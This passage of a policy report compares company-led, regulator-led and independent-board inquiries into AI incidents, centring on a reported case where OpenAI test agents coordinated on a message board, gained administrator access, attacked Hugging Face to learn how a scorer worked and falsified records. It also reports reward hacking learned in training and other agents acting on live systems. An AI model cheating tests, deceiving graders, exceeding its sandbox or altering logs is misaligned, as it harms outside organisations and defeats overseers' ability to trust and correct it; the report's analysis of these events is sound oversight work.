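Hugging Face published its findings first, in a 23-page report in late July to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). Outside forensic specialists supported the work (*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The main result was a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attacker (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI published its own account on 26 August as a long technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to check its key findings and suggest improvements. CrowdStrike doesn't seem to have published its own report. OpenAI describes the firm as one of the experts who assisted OpenAI's lawyers, so some of CrowdStrike's work may be under legal privilege.

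Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the outsiders' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day that OpenAI published its own. All three worked for METR, Greenblatt on contract from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

| Inquirer | Access | Period covered | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own logs, models, training records and staff | Mainly early May to late July; the first entry is from 20 April | What happened, why did the safeguards fail, and how can OpenAI prevent a repeat? | Training had rewarded cheating and workarounds; impossible tasks and missing safeguards made matters worse; early warnings did not lead to a strong enough response |
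| CrowdStrike | Not public | Not public | Are OpenAI's key findings right, and what should it change? | No separate report |
| Hugging Face | Its own systems, with contributions from OpenAI | 9 to 13 July | What did the intruder do? | About 17,600 actions, reaching systems in live use |
| Wijk and colleagues | Six days at OpenAI; about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning; more than 70,000 messages and files; conversations with staff | 7 to 13 July, with a brief look back to 26 June | How did the agents behave, reason and work together? | About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored |

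The six days were spread over three visits, although OpenAI had planned only one. It invited the team back after they asked how it had put the data together, and again after they pointed out gaps in the data. The team's understanding kept changing, as did OpenAI's. Until the third visit, for example, the team thought a word that kept appearing in the messages meant a phase of a project. It was the name of an agent, which had been directing much of the other agents' work.

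That mistake supports letting the company investigate, because its staff were there to correct it. But the correction took more than two weeks and came only after a third invitation. The transcripts were also so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. It treats this as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score.

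Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI had never switched that check on. Most of the work on the board went into fooling the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort, looking for information on how the scorer worked, as Cotra explains in a passage that Platformer quotes.

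The difference affects which fix would work. If agents break into other companies' systems to steal answers, storing the answers more securely might help, but it does little against agents that already have the answers and want to make their cheating look honest.

OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day as the technical report, does include the worry about the scorer. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's and Redwood's work informed its analysis, so they may have improved the company's account before anyone else read it. Hugging Face could hardly have found the agents' motive alone, because its servers recorded only what the agents did there, and the agents' reasoning was at OpenAI. It seems to have later softened its wording about the search for an answer key.

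OpenAI went further than anyone else in investigating how the models came to behave this way. It used automated tools to search millions of records from training and testing, and found that the worst kinds of cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a high score, so the training taught it that cheating works.

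OpenAI also counted 198 tasks, out of the 898 in ExploitGym, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent was allowed to keep reasoning, the more likely it was to join in.

The part about training is probably the best evidence in this case for letting the company lead. Wijk and colleagues could not have established it from a week of transcripts, and METR's own plan is to look for root causes in training.

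### The warnings that OpenAI's staff had

The ability to act the same day helps only if somebody recognises the problem. OpenAI's technical report lists at least three earlier chances to recognise it.

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the same trick, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the internal service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls and told the software's maker about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

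The July repair was quick and competent, but it treated the event as a security hole. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know that a message board existed or why it mattered. The team that had seen one in May apparently had not told them, or not in a way that registered. As in the hospital example, each team saw only its own part of the failure.

Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they moved fast. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training of the research model.

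OpenAI says much less about why the May observation did not lead to action. It is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately from the technical report. Its judgement of the early signs also varies slightly, since the technical report says some of them "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary says "should have". The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* suggests that the useful questions now are why the tests restarted, who authorised the restart, and who was told about the May observation.

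### The fixes

OpenAI's repairs correspond to the causes it listed. It is isolating its test environments more strictly and monitoring agents' written reasoning in many more tests. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. It is setting clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can halt a test. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, a rule that might have led to a different decision on 27 June.

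Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, which protected its own systems but could not change the agents' training. Wijk and colleagues' agreement excluded OpenAI's repairs, so they did not assess them. After the reports came out, researchers warned that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Much of the evidence that the repairs will work comes from OpenAI. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring tools for the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the monitors now in use were tuned the same way, they would be bound to do well when tested on the same incident.

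In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to get around OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had allowed the test, which counts in favour of voluntary access, but the results also suggest that the company's own tests had not been enough.

### What public bodies did

Hugging Face went to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to The Decoder. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation even when a company does report.

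American politicians mostly sent letters. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions with an August deadline. Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who called the decision to keep testing reckless, then sent 16 more and a request for records, due by 1 October. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a wider investigation. The Next Web, which lists these steps, points out that a senator's letter is not a subpoena and that companies often answer such letters with documents that reveal nothing. OpenAI had asked Congress for a law requiring developers to give written notice when a model gets around security controls.

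On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which the company had allegedly lost control of its agents, including the Hugging Face breach, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). The breach is therefore now before a court, even though the state's reporting law did not cover it.

The federal government has been moving from inviting AI developers to disclose incidents towards telling them to. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load. Anthropic had itself reported this to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and a few days later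 put a defence official in charge of designing a process for doing so. Three federal agencies then published voluntary advice on incident response.

### OpenAI set the terms

Critics of company-led investigation can point to the agreement with METR. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the outsiders would cover and could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty of them to protect its intellectual property, and the team paraphrased others.

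The outside investigation excluded major questions. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists three: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The outsiders also did not examine the message boards of May and June, or the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. For anyone worried about a company losing control of its models, that access may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes it, but no outsider has published a check of that description, though CrowdStrike may have made one privately.

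Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls. They still stand by their conclusions.

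Some of these objections have decent answers. OpenAI did not pay for the work, although it gave the team free use of its models, which the team valued at roughly $400,000. It widened the team's access twice when they found the data inadequate. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. An investigator with a subpoena might have obtained more documents, but might not have been in the building within nine days of the disclosure.

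The outsiders also reported things that OpenAI's technical report lacked. They counted the agents on the message board and those that joined the attack, and they showed how a single agent had handed out hundreds of assignments. According to Platformer, they found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human to the hacking. OpenAI's summary does mention agents that refused to take part, but an agent that refuses without reporting the hacking does little to help humans detect it.

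In roughly 7% of the transcripts the outsiders evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record, apparently as experiments. OpenAI concluded in its report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two findings may refer to different records, and the outsiders saw no successful changes to the original source of the transcripts. Still, the main argument for letting the company investigate is that it has the logs, and that argument gets weaker if agents learn to alter them.

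OpenAI left out information that nobody else could supply. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents and did not respond when asked. Trajectory Labs disclosed that it had told its agents never to give up, but OpenAI's report does not show whether its agents had similar instructions. According to The Next Web, researchers said after the report came out that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more websites than the company had disclosed.

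GovAI concluded that the voluntary investigations found concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. That seems fair. Within about five weeks, OpenAI and the outside investigators it invited explained the agents' behaviour in impressive detail, but they explained much less about the decisions of OpenAI's managers. An outsider whose access depends on those managers is in a weak position to press them on their decisions.

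### Anthropic's agreement and OpenAI's dismissals

Anthropic followed OpenAI's example in September 2026, when it asked METR to investigate incidents involving its Claude models. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic had first reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs itself. It found three cases, across six runs, in which Claude had reached real organisations' live systems. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the test environment, which an outside contractor ran, connected to the internet.

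In its review, Anthropic mainly blamed the configuration error. But one model carried on after concluding that it had probably reached a real system, and closing the connection does not explain why. METR's plan is meant to answer that sort of question. Its list of publications up to early November includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but no findings on these incidents.

Outsiders whom a company invites in also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated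 with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI has also denied claims that its legal team discouraged investigation of a separate incident in Germany. According to Gizmodo, Reuters had reported on that incident, citing researchers' findings and two anonymous people who said OpenAI had known about it for weeks.

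Nobody outside the company can settle either dispute from public information. A company may have good reasons to control how its staff share secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited. But METR's plan relies on interviews with staff, and OpenAI employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

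## The case for a public regulator in the lead, and which one

Some people want a public body to lead the inquiry, mainly because a regulator with the right powers can interview a company's staff and read its logs without the company's permission. They disagree about whether it should be the regulator for the field where the harm happened, such as medicine or banking, or a dedicated AI authority.

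Both camps base their case on two powers that public bodies have and outside researchers like METR lack. A public body can make a company hand over evidence it would rather withhold. It can also order repairs, including by competitors whose systems have the same fault but have not hurt anyone yet.

A company that leads its own inquiry also largely decides when everyone else finds out. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach before it told the Australian government, and then it emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal*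 asked about it.

But these powers exist only where a law grants them. Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definitions. So arguing for a public regulator to lead often means arguing for a new law too.

### The regulator that already knows the field

When a clinic gives a patient the wrong dose, a medical regulator knows how a prescription normally gets from doctor to patient and who should have caught the mistake. Its inspectors have visited clinics before. A team of AI specialists might find the fault in the model but miss that the clinic had stopped asking a second nurse to check the dose.

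Governments already rely heavily on regulators of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one and leaving out the United States and China. Of the 144 public bodies it identifies with a role in AI, only 31 are specific to AI, and the rest existed already.

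Financial supervisors seem to benefit most from this position. Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of 21 provisions in financial guidance as enforceable, although none of them creates a statutory duty. They explain that a bank that ignores its supervisor's advice can expect the supervisor to raise it at the next inspection. However, "enforceable" here means that the supervisor has enforcement powers, not that it has used them over AI.

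Finance also has a rule that would be useful for learning from AI incidents. Financial resilience laws make firms group related incidents to look for a common root cause, and Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in any of the AI rules they studied. The EU's version is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. A bank with forty small outages from one faulty program has to assess them together, so it can't dismiss each one as too small to matter.

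The drawback of using an existing regulator is that its reporting rules were written for other kinds of failure. If a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan, there may be no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction, so nobody has to report anything. Governments can fix this by adding AI to those rules. Israel's money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake raises suspicion, and India's cybersecurity agency lists AI-assisted attacks among the events organisations must report within six hours.

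Sector regulators have more difficulty acting against the developer. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions in sector-specific rules. Only four concern evaluating the AI model itself, and none of those four is enforceable. A financial regulator can tell a bank to stop using a model, but it may have no way to make the developer fix the model.

### The authority that could see a pattern

Suppose a European developer updates its language model, and afterwards the model sometimes ignores the decimal comma in scanned documents. A clinic uses the model to read prescriptions, and a patient who should get 2,5 milligrams of a blood thinner gets 25. A bank uses it to read loan applications, and turns down an applicant because the model read her monthly repayments of €412,50 as €41250.

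Suppose an AI model misreads numbers at a clinic, a bank and the tax office. The medical regulator responds to a dosing error by telling the clinic to add a pharmacist's check, and the financial regulator responds to a bad credit decision by telling the bank to review it. Both responses are sensible, but neither stops the model from misreading numbers at the tax office. An authority that received both reports could notice that they involve the same model and the same week.

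This is the best argument for a dedicated AI authority, and Schwab and colleagues' results support its claim that nobody sees the pattern. Every reporting duty they found requires one organisation to report on what it controls. None creates a body to combine the reports, and even the EU, which comes closest, mostly sees each developer separately.

A study of twenty jurisdictions found only 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, and confirmed in 78 other cases that no such provision existed. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Of the 27 provisions, 19 set no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are EU rules, and the third covers AI in Brazil's courts. No jurisdiction in the study outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to report serious incidents.

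The study covers what the rules require, so it can't show how well regulators investigate. The missing rules also don't prove that a dedicated authority would do better, since hardly anyone has tried one. Of the 31 bodies specific to AI, four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that has so far only been proposed in a bill.

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that the British government had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, because existing regulators would pick up some and miss others. It wanted the technology ministry to build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents.

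Since then Britain has gained expertise faster than powers. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and in July 2026 it published an account of nineteen events in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. But it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues count 44 British provisions on general-purpose AI, two of which concern serious incidents. The one aimed at developers is a voluntary template.

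### The EU AI Office's first case

The AI Office comes closest to being a working example of a dedicated authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's similar incidents are the AI Office's first real test. Accounts differ on how far it has got. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.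 The Commission had asked, among other things, whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. That would be about five months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, whereas METR's team was in OpenAI's offices within nine days. The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Office had no enforcement powers until August and a formal case has to hold up in court. Still, it suggests that a regulator who waits for formal powers may arrive after the engineers have changed most of the system.

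The AI Office may also find that the law does not cover the case. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but the lawyers in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, dispute this reading. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report even that breach. An AI authority with the right experts can therefore still spend its first months arguing about whether it has the power to investigate.

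### Washington's disclosure process

The American government has moved quickly but with less legal backing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs its AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, which has told companies that it will not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. The defence undersecretary Emil Michael is designing the task force's disclosure process, which will cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

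The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The White House says the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't report.

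The voluntary advice that three federal agencies published the next day is more precise about what to report. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so compromises its operator's limits, even if it harms nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into those actions, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the event is usually treated as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies also want companies to analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart the system. OpenAI did not do that in early July, when it resumed its tests after repairing the security hole.

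Faster reporting solves only part of the problem. Hoefer describes a false crime tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. A duty to disclose immediately would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week or two, because nobody at the company knew about the tip for most of that time.

In November the task force also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

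Congress could give all this a legal basis. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that it set up an incident-reporting regime. Three broader proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, the news outlet Transformer reported that month. Each would create a dedicated regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. If such evaluators had already been working at OpenAI, they might have heard about its first message board in May, when an internal team noticed it. None of the three proposals is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so states would still have claims to the same incident even if a federal regulator took the lead.

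### Four ways to choose a lead

When several regulators have a claim, there still has to be a rule for who goes first. The case of the missing decimal comma shows how much this rule matters. Suppose the woman who was refused a loan complains to the financial regulator on Monday, the clinic reports the overdose to the medical regulator on Thursday, and nobody informs the AI authority.

**Choosing by harm** gives the lead to the regulator whose field covers the worst harm, here the medical regulator. This rule is easy to apply early on, because a patient in intensive care is quickly noticed. It also puts people in charge who will ask why no pharmacist questioned a dose ten times too high. But the worst harm can change during an inquiry. If investigators find that the bank wrongly refused four thousand people, it is not obvious how to weigh them against one patient. The medical regulator also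 has little reason to investigate the bank.

Assigning the lead **by cause** gives it to the regulator responsible for whatever went wrong. Here the model update was at fault, so the AI authority would lead, and it can order the one repair that would help the clinic, the bank and the tax office. But on Thursday nobody knows the cause, which could be a broken scanner at the clinic. Because the rule depends on what the investigation finds, it works better for handing over a case than for opening one. The American definition of a control incident has a similar weakness, because somebody must first find out whether an attacker was involved.

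EU law avoids some of this where the AI Office alone supervises a system because one company built both the system and its model. Who built them is usually clear from the start. That rule would not help if the clinic bought its prescription reader from another firm.

Under a first-notice rule, the regulator that hears about an incident first leads the investigation. This lets someone start securing the logs right away instead of waiting for a meeting. But it could also put bank examiners in charge of an inquiry into an overdose. More seriously, a company that must notify several authorities could pick the most lenient one and tell it first.

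The agencies can settle their roles in a written agreement before an incident happens. It might require the first agency that hears of an incident to secure the evidence, the medical regulator to lead while patients are in danger, and both sector regulators to tell the AI authority within two days if a general-purpose model was involved. Once two reports named the same model, the AI authority would take over investigating what is wrong with the model, and the other regulators would continue investigating the clinic and the bank.

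An agreement like that seems the most sensible choice because it uses each of the other three rules at the stage where that rule works best. But it can cover only the situations its drafters thought of, and it can't give agencies powers they don't have by law. If an agency can legally use evidence from another inquiry only with the company's consent, the company can still slow everything down. An agreement also doesn't guarantee that the AI authority will recognise a pattern across two reports when one is about drug doses and the other is about mortgages.

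### What the authority would do with the reports

Gomez and colleagues have a proposal for that last step. They designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need a response from more than one country. An assessor asks, in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the event, and how certain is that?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military uses?
3. Is it an event that always counts, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control?
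4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Has it done a recognised kind of harm, at a level that counts as severe or catastrophic?
6. Would containing it take several countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country cause harm in others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a fault that other systems or countries share?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries should coordinate their response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. The third question follows the World Health Organization's practice of requiring countries to report even a single case of a disease such as smallpox. The fourth, borrowed from DORA, would link the overdose to the loan. If clinics and banks in several countries used the same model, the result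 would probably be an alert.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on paper against ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events in which AI had an obvious role, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign. They were harder to apply to harm that builds up slowly. At its peak, for example, the Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour, but each might score only two or three on a five-point severity scale.

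Some harms have no single event to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Counting this as an incident would trigger constant alerts, while excluding it would mean that no one ever investigates. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms the way banks treat fraud, by accepting that some level always exists and investigating when it changes abnormally.

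The test was fairly gentle, because the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and did the scoring. They acknowledge that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category on the scale's numerical descriptions, yet both came out as "escalate". The result seems to have depended on a judgement about the total harm, which another assessor might make differently.

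In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a three-phase regime that would give an American agency much stronger powers over a much narrower set of events.

In the preparatory phase, before releasing a frontier system, a developer writes a "national security case" arguing step by step that the system does not threaten national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit a software flaw. Any event that weakens one of these claims is an incident, even if nobody has used the model for an attack. This gives near misses a precise definition, which most laws lack.

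In the rapid response phase, the developer tells the agency within 24 hours, and the agency can coordinate emergency containment. In the last phase, the agency investigates the cause. It can test the model extensively, see some of its internal workings and read the documentation. It can then require improvements from every developer to which the lesson applies. Ortega modelled the parts of this process on American regimes for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, on the grounds that the worst accidents in those fields, as in AI, could kill thousands.

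The definition depends on how well the developer writes its case, because it is hard to show that an incident weakens a vague claim. The regime also covers only systems that the public can already use, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, although Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too. It would certainly not cover the decimal comma incident, which did not threaten national security.

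### Can regulators do it?

Sceptics often say that regulators do not understand AI well enough to lead, and the evidence partly supports them. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out in early October that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had no visible part in the task force's work. CISA did, however, help write the advice on incidents later that month. Elsewhere, the officials who know most about models often have the least authority. Eleven of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

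Regulators can hire outside experts. The AI Office, for example, has a contract with METR for advice on assessing the risk of losing control of a model. This brings in expertise, but it also means the regulator and the companies depend on some of the same few outsiders.

The expertise an investigator needs depends on the cause of the incident. Thallam argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If so, an ordinary cybersecurity inspector could have found the problem. This argument fits Anthropic's configuration error well but fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating. An inspector using a network checklist would not have examined the training.

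Capacity is the harder problem, because AI companies are reviewing tens of thousands of odd episodes. A regulator could leave most of the analysis to the companies, check a sample, and lead only the inquiries that meet criteria like those of Gomez and colleagues. But the company would still decide how to describe an episode, and a dull description may keep it out of the sample.

A regulator may also have to judge its own work. Suppose the medical regulator had approved the clinic's prescription reader after tests that used only whole numbers. A thorough inquiry would find that the approval was part of the problem, and the regulator has an obvious reason to end the inquiry before it gets that far. A dedicated AI authority would face the same temptation if a company had fully followed the authority's rules and the accident still happened.

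Political pressure can make this worse. The Commerce Department's centre for AI safety and standards is supposed to be independent, but the White House recently asked some of the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). An administration that has promised both to win the AI race and to keep AI safe may not welcome a finding that it neglected one promise for the other.

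A regulator can reduce the conflict by giving the inquiry to staff who had no part in the approval, or by asking another agency to review the findings. American aviation, one of Ortega's models, goes further by having the National Transportation Safety Board investigate crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration write the rules. Ortega's own regime gives both jobs to one agency.

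## The case for an independent board that assigns no blame

Supporters of an independent board argue that a regulator has a conflict of interest as an investigator, because its own decisions may have contributed to the accident. They add that people speak more freely to an investigator who cannot fine or prosecute them. They therefore want inquiries meant for learning to be run by a body separate from regulators, police and courts.

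### When the regulator is part of the cause

In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that failures by the aviation regulator, the FAA, were among the causes. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had not acted on data about near misses there. Its own investigators might have reached the same conclusion, but they would have had to tell their employer that its route had contributed to the collision.

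The US statute governing the NTSB, reproduced in fedlexgraph's *Chapter 11*, lets the transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, take part in an air accident inquiry but not in deciding the probable cause. The board may ask the secretary to gather the facts of an accident only if nobody has alleged that the government did something wrong or failed to act. The board must also publish its findings on how well other agencies prevent accidents.

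For AI, the strength of this part of the argument depends on whether a regulator approved the product. The FDA clears many AI medical devices before hospitals can buy them, so it may have to explain its own approval when one fails. No American law yet requires a regulator to approve a frontier model, so there is usually no approval to explain. If Congress creates a regulator that can block dangerous models, that regulator might have to explain why it didn't block a model that later fails.

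### Would people talk?

The Hugging Face inquiries left open why OpenAI did not act on what one of its teams saw in May. Candour would matter most on this question, because the answer is probably in meetings, messages and people's memories rather than in the agents' transcripts.

Whether a promise not to punish makes people more candid is an empirical question. But even if it does, a board can promise only that it will not punish anyone itself. A prosecutor can still bring charges, and an employer can still fire a witness. OpenAI, not a regulator, dismissed three researchers in October. An AI board would need a law that protects witnesses from their employers too.

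Learning from incidents doesn't necessarily require a separate agency. Britain's air, sea and rail accident investigators belong to the Department for Transport but reach their own conclusions. A regulator could set up a similar unit and keep the unit's evidence away from enforcement staff. How well that works depends on whether witnesses trust the arrangement and whether the regulator's head can cut the unit's budget after an awkward report.

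### How the NTSB works

The president appoints the NTSB's five members with the Senate's consent. No more than three can belong to the same party, and at least three must have relevant expertise, such as safety engineering or accident reconstruction. The board sends its budget requests to Congress and the president at the same time, and no other agency can require approval first. By statute, the president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025, however, the White House dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, without giving a reason at the time, so this protection may be weaker than it looks.

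The board can subpoena witnesses and documents. If somebody refuses, the board can go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt, according to the official text on govinfo. Its staff can enter an accident site and inspect any related record, including electronic ones. Federal regulations also give the board the first right to the wreckage, according to FindLaw.

The board relies heavily on the companies involved. Under its "party system", it invites organisations whose products, staff or activities played a role to send technical experts. In an air accident, the parties always include the FAA and may include the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union. Lawyers, insurers and people representing victims cannot take part. The parties help to collect and interpret the facts and can propose conclusions, but the board's own staff write the analysis and its members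 vote on the cause.

The NTSB's party system lets companies involved in an accident help establish the facts, which gives the board much of the inside knowledge that makes company-led inquiries attractive. But those companies have a great deal of money at stake. RAND, a research institute that reviewed the system for the board about 25 years ago, warned that their fear of lawsuits could compromise an inquiry.

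The board's main sanction is to bar a company from taking part in an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had published information before the board had checked it. Tesla still had to provide evidence. The board has also investigated other automated cars, including the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona that year.

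The NTSB's findings are not entirely free of blame, since it names a "probable cause" that newspapers tend to report as a verdict. But the finding has little direct legal effect, because courts cannot admit any part of the board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Lawyers can use the factual reports that individual investigators write, so a victim's family can learn what happened, but it has to prove fault without the board's conclusion about the cause.

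### Who goes first

Under the U.S. Code (2017), most NTSB investigations have priority over those of any other federal agency. Other agencies can still run their own inquiries and question witnesses, and the law requires all the agencies to share relevant information promptly.

There are three important limits on this priority:

- If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chairman, finds signs that somebody may have caused the accident through an intentional criminal act, the FBI takes the lead. The board can continue its own investigation.
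- The priority applies only to federal agencies. When the board investigates a road accident, it works alongside any state inquiry, including a criminal one.
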